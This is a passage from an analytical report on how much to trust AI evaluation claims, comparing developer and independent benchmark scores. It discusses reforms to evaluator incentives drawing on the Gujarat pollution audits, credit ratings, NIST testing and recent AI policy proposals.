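People tend to believe an admission that hurts the person making it, because few evaluators would make one if it were false. The same reasoning applies to the company's "unsafe" in the table. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) had stated that the company trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The company explained in the correction that the training data had come from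 a reshuffled mix that also included the public test questions. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent this. Its assurance that it had not trained on the semi-private questions used for the reported scores deserves less weight, because it serves the company's interest.

The same reasoning supports the British institute's unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra and the American centre's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival.

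A finding may only appear to be against an evaluator's interest. If the company in the example discovers that alarming reports attract investors, it might start calling 30% of its safe models "unsafe". An "unsafe" rating would then lower the chance that a model is safe to only 33%, instead of 8%. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, though that rating also brought burdensome restrictions.

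Readers can also misjudge an evaluator's bias. The agency's "safe" verdict is convincing only because the agency clears so few unsafe models. If the agency is instead protecting a national industry and clears 40% of unsafe models, its "safe" verdict raises the chance that a model is safe to 64%, not 93%. A reader who expects every government tester to be overcautious would trust that agency far too much.

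Repeated "safe" results are also less reassuring when the reader is unsure how biased the company's tests are. Suppose the company runs two separate tests and reports "safe" both times. If the reader knows that each test passes 40% of unsafe models, the chance that the model is safe rises to 85%. If the reader thinks the figure is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, the chance rises only to 78%, because a very lenient company would often report "safe" twice even for an unsafe model.

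A company's silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose the company hides all 65 of its "unsafe" results and also has 200 untested models, half of them safe. It is silent about 265 models, of which 105 are safe, so silence lowers the chance that a model is safe only from 50% to 40%. A published "unsafe" result would have lowered it to 8%.

### Developers' scores and outside scores

Nobody knows the error rates of companies and agencies, but anyone can compare a developer's published score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench suits this comparison because its tasks are public. An AI agent has to complete them by typing commands into a computer. One task is to train a small program that predicts Yelp review ratings.

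Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists results from a testing firm that ran every model in the same harness, Terminus 2. An unsigned web page, *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, collects developers' published scores for their own models. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's launch, as reported in AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*.

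| Model | Developer's score (%) | Vals AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Same harness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 67.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 7.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 9.5 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3 | 64.1 | 13.2 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1 | 58.4 | 16.7 | No |

All five developers reported higher scores than the outside evaluator, Vals AI. The gaps are smallest for Google and Anthropic, which used the same harness as Vals AI. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in Codex, its own programming tool, which probably explains part of the difference.

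OpenAI's tool, Codex, evidently doesn't always raise a model's score, at least when an outsider runs it. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got 59% in its general index but 56% in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse in Codex, at 37% compared with 40%.

An outsider's score can also be too low. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 53.9% when it reasoned before acting and 58.4% when it didn't, although reasoning normally helps with difficult tasks. The lower score may be due to chance, or the model may have run out of time, since Vals AI stopped each task after a fixed period. A developer knows its own model, so it would be more likely to notice and fix such a problem.

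#### Scores for competitors' models

Companies also publish scores for their competitors' models, and they have an incentive to make those models look worse. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's figures for three Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Anthropic's.

| Model | OpenAI's figure (%) | Anthropic's figure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
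| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |

OpenAI gave its own GPT-5.5 a score of 88.0%, which is higher than OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5 but the same as Anthropic's. *Claude Opus 4.8 vs. GPT 5.5*, a blog post by Composio, which sells software for AI agents, gives a third figure for Opus 4.8, 74.6%.

Anthropic seems to have treated OpenAI's models fairly in two cases. On version 2.0, it gave GPT-5.2-Codex 64.7%, slightly more than the 64.0% OpenAI claimed. On version 4.0, it reportedly gave GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, while Artificial Analysis, which had no model of its own to promote, measured 59.1%. Anthropic's figure is between the two scores Artificial Analysis got with different harnesses, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic marked its rival down.

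Some of these differences arise because companies copy scores instead of running the tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them, and reran the competing models under one setup in only eight, as the French company Mistral did for its Mistral 7B model. Copying saves money and is sometimes unavoidable because the other model isn't available to run. But a reader who doesn't know which scores are copied can't tell whether a gap comes from the models or from the way two companies tested them.

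### When a gap is too small to show bias

An AI agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so two honest testers will rarely get the same score. If both run the same tasks, the difficulty is the same for each, and only luck on individual attempts separates them. For *n* tasks with *r* attempts at each, where the model has a chance pⱼ of passing task *j*, the standard error of one tester's score is

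√( Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / r ) / n

A task adds nothing to this sum if the model always passes or always fails it, and adds the most, 0.25, if the model passes it half the time.

Artificial Analysis ran the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each. If, for illustration, half of the tasks always turned out the same way and the other half were coin tosses, the standard error of its score would be √(33 × 0.25 / 3) / 66, or 2.5 points. The difference between two such testers' scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points (2.5 × √2), so luck alone would produce a gap of 7 points or less about 95% of the time. The gap between Anthropic's and Artificial Analysis's scores for Astra is 1.2 points, or between two and three of the 198 attempts, which is far too small to show bias.

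Terminal-Bench 2.0 has more tasks, but Vals AI reports the success rate for a single attempt at each. On the same assumption, two testers who each make one attempt per task could differ by up to about 11 points by luck. If the developer averaged enough attempts to remove almost all the luck from its score, the limit would be about 7.5 points. The gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 are below both limits, while those for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are above both. Luck can't easily explain OpenAI's larger gaps, but the different harness might. To show bias, a critic would need a gap that remains when both testers use the same settings.

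Small gaps can add up to strong evidence if they all favour the same side. By luck alone, ten separate comparisons would all favour the developer about once in 1,024 times. Two of the comparisons in the table above use the same harness, and both would favour the developer by luck one time in four.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model leads a benchmark. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. By Anthropic's own figures, it beat GPT-5.2-Codex by 0.7 points, less than one task out of 89. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.6 did no better than the non-reasoning version of Opus 4.5. Independent rankings have the same weakness. In a later one, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, the top three models are only 3.1 points apart, or about two tasks.

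### How many scores come only from developers

Most published scores have no second measurement to compare them with. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, has built a database that shows who reported each score and what information is missing. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation Cards*).

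For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, and it was usually not the developer. The developer was the only party that had reported a score for 15.1% of combinations on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The database isn't a representative sample, so these figures are weak evidence against the common complaint that companies evaluate their own models. Much of it comes from public rankings that run the same test on hundreds of models, including many that few people use. A score featured in a major launch counts no more than a score for an obscure model. Reuel and colleagues also warn that results missing from their sources probably differ from those they collected. A private test of whether a model can help make a weapon is unlikely to appear in the database, so the 0.8% doesn't mean that outsiders check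 most companies' safety claims.

The database had 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and only 13% came from OpenAI. But the only score listed on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark OpenAI had paid for, was OpenAI's own.

Where several parties did report, they often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which at least two organisations had scored the same model by the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Many of these disagreements may be between two outsiders, so the figure doesn't show how often companies exaggerate their scores. Some may also be due to chance, which can easily produce a 5% gap on a test with 66 tasks. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. That range is too wide for chance to explain, so the organisations probably ran the test differently.

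Missing details make such disagreements hard to resolve. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with two basic settings, the maximum length of the answer and the "temperature", which controls how much the model varies its answers. At least one was missing from 96.5% of results. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. The database may have missed some settings that developers gave elsewhere, but outsiders appear slightly better at explaining what they did.

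### Independence, competence and access

An evaluator with no stake in a result may still lack the skill or access to test a model well. For some questions, only the company has the data. Sarma and colleagues say developers are best placed to measure how much of their own AI research they have automated, but may be reluctant to share the figures for competitive, regulatory or reputational reasons.

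*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for judging how much control an evaluator really has. It distinguishes design authority (control over what the test covers and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, money and model access the test needs). Combining the two gives four situations.

| | Others control the resources | The evaluator controls the resources |
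|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator controls the design** | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |
| **Others control the design** | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |

The framework's best case is called "constrained" independence because even those evaluators lacked the money to expand or continue their work. The framework also covers the terms of access, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and whether the evaluator can publish and repeat it without anyone's permission.

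Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 evaluation projects involving African languages, institutions or users. In one, the African research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a test covering six African languages. Masakhane used free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models, and several of the researchers worked for the company. Masakhane could publish its results, but OpenAI could have ended the work by withdrawing access. Two projects were highly independent, and their teams controlled both the resources and the design. One of these, a South African study of opinions expressed in tweets, relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, so independence doesn't always require a large budget.

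No project that controlled only the design of its test had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the test, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They also count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a company's free credits as only partly so. That is reasonable when the company's models are being tested, although a charity can also decline to renew its grant.

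By Adan and colleagues' framework, the American testing centre's staff are more independent when they test DeepSeek's downloaded models than when they test an unreleased American one, though Adan and colleagues don't apply it to the centre themselves. A developer testing its own model has both kinds of control but still has a conflict of interest, so control alone doesn't make an evaluator trustworthy.

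#### Joint government testing

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that an international network of ten government AI institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing for the July 2025 test, and translated and checked material in Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform with its own scoring instructions. The published reports don't show Kenya running a model in any of the tests, but they don't show Canada doing so either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work. The EU's AI Office did the reverse in July 2025, running hacking tests that others had designed.

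Because of this division, a report with ten governments' names on it represents fewer than ten independent checks. In the invented example, one "safe" verdict from the cautious agency raises the chance of safety from 50% to 93%, and a second, fully independent verdict would raise it to 99.5%. If the second agency only signs the first one's results, the chance stays at 93%. The joint tests did include some real repetition. Australia ran its own tests in Mandarin in February 2025, and France, South Korea and Australia ran tests of their own in July.

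Institutes that don't run the models can still improve a test by finding mistakes in its scoring. In July 2025, the language models that judged the answers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model was the judge. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. The people best able to notice the errors had little power to correct them, though Adan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors.

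All of this evidence comes from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. Kenya or Canada may have run models without this appearing in the reports, or may have preferred to specialise in language work. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how the institutes agreed on their roles.

### Which claims deserve more trust

The ratings below are judgements based on each evaluator's incentives, access and record, and assume that the reader knows nothing else about the claim.

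| Claim | Trust | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Company:** our model scored this much on a public benchmark | Fairly high | Outsiders can rerun it, but the company chose the settings |
| **Company:** our model narrowly beats its rivals | Low | Luck or a different harness can reverse a small lead |
| **Company:** our model lacks a dangerous ability | Low to moderate | Weak testing gives the same result |
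| **Company:** our model is dangerous, or we made a mistake | High | Usually costly to admit, unless the publicity helps |
| **Government:** a foreign rival's model scored badly | Fairly high for public tests, lower for the headline | Others can check the scores, but officials choose the comparison |
| **Government:** a leading domestic model is dangerous | High | It may anger the developer and political superiors |
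| **Government:** a domestic model is safe | Depends on the agency | Convincing from one that fears blame, weak from one that protects industry |
| **Third party:** these models rank in this order | Fairly high for large gaps | All models face the same conditions, which may not suit each one |
| **Third party:** an unreleased model is safe | Moderate | The developer controls access and sometimes publication |
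| **Anyone:** no published result | Very little information | The evaluator may have found nothing, hidden something or never tested |

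## Arrangements that change an evaluator's incentives

Readers can correct for an evaluator's bias if they know its direction, but reducing the bias would be better. Most reforms try to do this by changing who chooses the evaluator, who pays it or who checks its work. The best evidence that such changes can work comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, picked at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

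They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the new auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

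Duflo and her team also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
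|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The reformed plants also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties.

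Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still falsify the report. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks.

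They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment. A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), objects that almost any independent audit would have looked good beside such a bad system. This is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere. But the old system's central feature, that companies chose and paid their own auditors, is also common in AI.

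### What may not transfer to AI

Pollution auditors and engineers measured the same chemicals with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI testers, however, can get very different results because one found a better prompt or allowed more attempts. A bonus for agreeing with a second tester could then encourage both to use the same weak method. Rewarding an auditor for finding a dangerous ability that a second tester can reproduce would be better, although it would give auditors little reason to report that a model is safe.

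Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities. Random assignment makes little difference if only two or three are available. AI auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive, but these give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

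More money is also at stake in AI evaluation than in the Gujarat audits. Suppose an auditor would lose $5 million of future work if a false report were exposed, and there is a 20% chance that a repeat check would expose it. Lying then has an expected cost of $1 million. A plant in Gujarat could hardly have offered that much, but an AI developer with a major launch at risk easily could, perhaps as a later consulting contract.

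Finally, the Gujarat regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at least once at about 10% of the plants. If no one can penalise an AI developer for a bad result, more truthful audits might inform customers without making any model safer.

### Credit ratings and the firm that pays

A credit-rating agency faces a similar conflict of interest when the borrower pays for the rating. American agencies sold their ratings to investors, then began charging borrowers in the early 1970s. Moody's made the change a few years before Standard & Poor's, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

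John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying S&P. After S&P started charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. The timing and the pattern both suggest that payment affected the ratings, although this wasn't a randomised experiment.

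Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. One compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

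More competition doesn't necessarily make evaluators more accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained business, the ratings of Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative. But Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more accurate for firms also covered by Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid. Competition seems to expose inflated ratings when someone other than the borrower pays the rival agency, but when borrowers pay both, it gives them another place to shop for a high rating.

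A weakness of having investors pay for credit ratings is that others can learn the ratings without paying. Similarly, when a customer commissions an AI test, its competitors can benefit from the result for free. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law only ordered a study, and regulators never created the board.

### Tests that developers can't see in advance

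NIST's face-recognition tests address a different incentive, that of developers to inflate their own scores. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on private photographs, so they can't train on the test or choose a favourable scoring method. NIST also limits how often a developer can submit, which makes it harder to try many versions and keep the one that scores best by chance.

NIST publishes the results of its face-recognition tests under the developers' names, including unflattering ones. In 2019, it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Amazon sold face-recognition software to police but hadn't submitted it for testing, so even a fair test couldn't reveal much about it.

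In July 2026, NIST began to apply this approach more widely in a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests and plans a public leaderboard showing each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

The programme is still small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, which isn't enough for a ranking. The tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, but not weapons knowledge or hacking. The evaluation period began in August, according to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns readers not to assume that a model will do equally well on other data.

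NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so its staff have less opportunity to favour a company. They have more discretion over the choice of datasets, because in the early phases they select those that look useful and easy to add. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could record them as they arrive.

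### Why a random private test encourages broader improvement

A company can train only for the subjects it expects in a test, even when the exact questions are secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues use game theory in *Strategic Evaluation* to show how an evaluator can discourage this by also hiding which subjects it will test.

Suppose ten skills matter equally to the public, but the evaluator has tests for only four. A developer has 100 hours of training to divide among the skills, and *h* hours on a skill produce a score of 10√*h*, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. If the developer knows which four skills the evaluator will test, it will spend 25 hours on each. If it thinks all ten are equally likely to be tested, it will spend 10 hours on each.

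| | Developer knows the four skills | Developer expects any of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the test | 50 | 32 |
| Average over all ten skills | 20 | 32 |

Secrecy makes the model better overall but lowers its test score. A reader who saw only the scores would prefer the worse model.

In the general version, each task *f* has an importance μ(*f*), and a model θ performs it at level *f*(θ). The model's value to the public is the sum of μ(*f*) × *f*(θ) over all tasks. The evaluator draws one task at random from those it has. A developer who thinks task *f* will appear with probability π(*f*) trains the model to maximise the sum of π(*f*) × *f*(θ). If π and μ are equal, this is also the best model for the public. Otherwise, the public's loss is at most

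4 × B × TV(μ, π)

Here B is the largest difference that any two models can show on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. In the example, TV is 0.6 when the developer expects only the four skills and zero when it expects all ten equally. The formula gives an upper limit well above the actual loss of 12 points, so it is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting the loss.

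This mechanism relies on the developer overestimating how many skills the evaluator can test. The evaluator has no tests for six of the ten skills, and the developer trains for those six only because it doesn't know that.

#### Leakage and noise

The developer learns more each time the evaluator publishes which tasks it used. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are N tasks in all, Truong and colleagues show that the limit on the public's loss grows in proportion to

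*kt* / (*kt* + N)

The evaluator can slow this by using fewer tasks per round, but that makes the scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of its average over *k* tasks is about σ/√*k*. With 1,000 tasks and a σ of 20 points, the trade-off looks like this.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Leakage term after 10 rounds | Leakage term after 100 rounds |
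|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 2 points | 50% | 91% |

An evaluator that uses ten tasks per round can't reliably separate models that are only a few points apart. Giving every model the same ten tasks removes some of the luck, but a model that happens to be good at those ten still gains an unfair lead.

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding gaps in the test and adding tasks to fill them, so that what the developer has learned goes out of date. They simulated 200 rounds using data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator initially knew four. Without new tasks, the developer's training drifted further from what the public needed, but when the evaluator kept correcting the test, this mismatch peaked and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them,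 which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

The developers in this simulation were mathematical models, and real ones may react more slowly or guess better. Real evaluators may also struggle to add tasks fast enough. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known academic collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. A private test reduces gaming by the developer, but it also makes the evaluator's mistakes harder for outsiders to find, so they have to trust the evaluator more.

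### Evaluators who work inside a company

Private tests and random draws do not give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing embedded third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator can see how a company tests its models and ask for records that an outsider wouldn't know about. This could address weak elicitation, which is hard to detect from a published report. But a company that invites evaluators in can usually ask them to leave, and they may not be able to publish without its consent. OpenAI had a right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and similar terms for an embedded evaluator would let the company control what the public learns.

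Working alongside a company's staff can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Research by Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Gujarat, the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. A contract could copy some of those incentives by fixing the length of the appointment, paying the evaluator with money from outside the company, and letting a third party decide what is too confidential to publish. The best sign that the pledges are working would be that the evaluator published a finding the host company disliked.

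Other arrangements make evaluators less dependent on a developer's invitation. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice tells developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "safe harbour" to protect outside evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing. A researcher could then test a released model without the developer's approval. However, attackers might pose as researchers to use the same protection, and it wouldn't help anyone test a model before release.

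#### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised internal controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that would oversee the work. No one can enforce these promises in court.

Having the auditor report to a board committee could help, because the committee's members are less involved in a launch than the managers are. But they still represent the company's owners, who gain from the launch, and the company still hires the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. Public companies in the United States also hire their own auditors, but since 2002 a separate board has inspected those auditors and can fine them. An AI auditor under the accord faces no equivalent inspections or fines.

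The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the target date for minimum standards on internal controls, so they will choose them before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The auditors might then be able to improve the standards, or each company might be able to pick an auditor whose views it already knows.

### State laws on reporting and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new advanced model. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, and they may not make misleading statements about those risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

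New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These laws make it illegal to withhold some information, and whistleblower protection makes them harder to evade. But neither requires an independent audit, so a developer can still decide how hard to look for dangers, and it has less to report if it finds none.

Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering yearly third-party audits. New York dropped that requirement from its final law. A yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315 would change little if the developer could still choose, pay and replace the auditor.

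Two California bills focus on auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to find out that an auditor has a bad reputation, but an auditor who is merely lenient may never do anything that counts as misconduct.

SB 813, as originally proposed, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (fathomai) promotes a similar model, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in to gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

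The prospect of legal protection gives developers a reason to take part, and competition might keep costs down. But the credit-rating evidence suggests that competition is risky when the company being evaluated chooses the evaluator. If one verifier passes 60% of models and another passes 90%, developers will prefer the second. The government would have to detect the leniency, which it can do only by repeating some of the tests, and then revoke that verifier's licence.

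### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists has made the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the AI industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would no longer need to please a developer to win their next job, and new firms could enter the market without first finding a client.

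Random assignment removes the reward for a lenient reputation, but an auditor who receives the same fee for any report can still save money by doing little work, so the system would need repeat checks. The industry fee is also optional, so a developer that fears an audit could refuse to join. Fewer would refuse if taking part were a condition of selling to the government, but this would give the clearinghouse more power over which models reach the market.

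Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent nonprofit run a pooled industry fund. The nonprofit would set eligibility rules for assessors and approve their methods, with advice from industry and civil society. This would protect assessors from some political pressure, but the companies funding it could threaten to stop paying.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | What the developer can still do |
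|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Replace the auditor or leave the accord |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer | Choose the most lenient |
| Pooled fund | The fund sets who is eligible | The industry jointly | Stop contributing or refuse access |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The industry, through optional fees | Decline to join |
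| NIST's held-out tests | NIST runs them itself | Mainly taxpayers | Decline to submit a model |

### Protecting government evaluators

A clearinghouse would move some of the pressure from companies to the government officials who run it. The federation recognises this problem and warns that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how independent federal agencies can be. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

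#### Fixed terms

A long fixed term gives a director less reason to worry about the next appointment. Consistent with this, Clare Leaver found that electricity regulators with longer terms reviewed prices more often. A long term would also address the insecurity at CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026. But a fixed term is useful only if superiors have to respect it. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, although she was less than halfway through a four-year term.

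Congress could house the evaluator in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president alone. Similar protection would make it harder to remove an incompetent director, and companies might be slower to share secrets with a body that answers to Congress. A director with a secure term could also still hope for a later job in the industry. A waiting period before such a job would help, but it would deter some of the few people qualified to run the tests.

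#### A duty to publish

Firing McEntarfer could not suppress the jobs figures, because her agency had already published them on a date announced in advance. An AI testing centre could similarly list every model it tests and publish a short conclusion on each by a fixed deadline. It could keep dangerous details secret or release them after the developer has fixed the problem.

Even the list of tested models would be valuable. In the earlier invented example, readers learned little when a company published no result for a model, because they couldn't tell whether the company had found it unsafe or hadn't tested it. If they knew the company had tested it, they would lower their estimate of the chance that it was safe from 50% to 8%.

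The main drawback of requiring CAISI to publish its results is that some developers might stop sharing unreleased models if they knew a bad result would become public. Officials could also respond by writing vague conclusions or skipping tests that might embarrass the government. A yearly testing plan that outside scientists help to set would make skipped tests easier to notice.

#### Appeals and outside review

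A right of appeal protects developers from overreach by making an agency explain its evidence to someone else. The EU already gives companies access to its courts. But appeals take time and favour companies with good lawyers, and a restriction may do most of its damage before a judge rules. A technical review within, say, ten days would have suited the Fable 5 case better than a lawsuit that outlasted the restriction.

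Appeals can also make lenient officials more lenient, because no developer will challenge an undeserved clearance. To balance this, another public body or an independent scientific panel would need the right to appeal clearances.

Outside review could do the same job without waiting for a complaint. A second team, perhaps from an allied government's institute, could repeat a random 20% of tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If the repeat tests cost as much as the originals, this would raise the testing budget by about 20%. The two teams might still miss the same problems, and both governments may want a reassuring result about a model their armed forces use.

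#### Separating measurement from restriction

An agency that both measures danger and restricts products may adjust its measurements to justify its decisions. The United States separates these roles in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. The transportation secretary must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them.

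In the Fable 5 case, one office in the Commerce Department tested models and another restricted them, so the two roles were already partly separated. This didn't help much because the restricting office didn't have to wait for the testers' findings or explain why it disagreed with them. The separation would be more useful if the restricting office had to cite the measurement behind a restriction and answer the testers in public. These requirements would slow down an urgent decision, so an agency would need the power to impose a short pause first, with an expiry date.

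Even with separation, officials would expect to be blamed for allowing a dangerous model, so they might still restrict too much. Separation also works badly without the other protections. A director with a secure term can safely keep quiet unless there is a duty to publish, and a director who does publish may lose the job for it if the term isn't secure.
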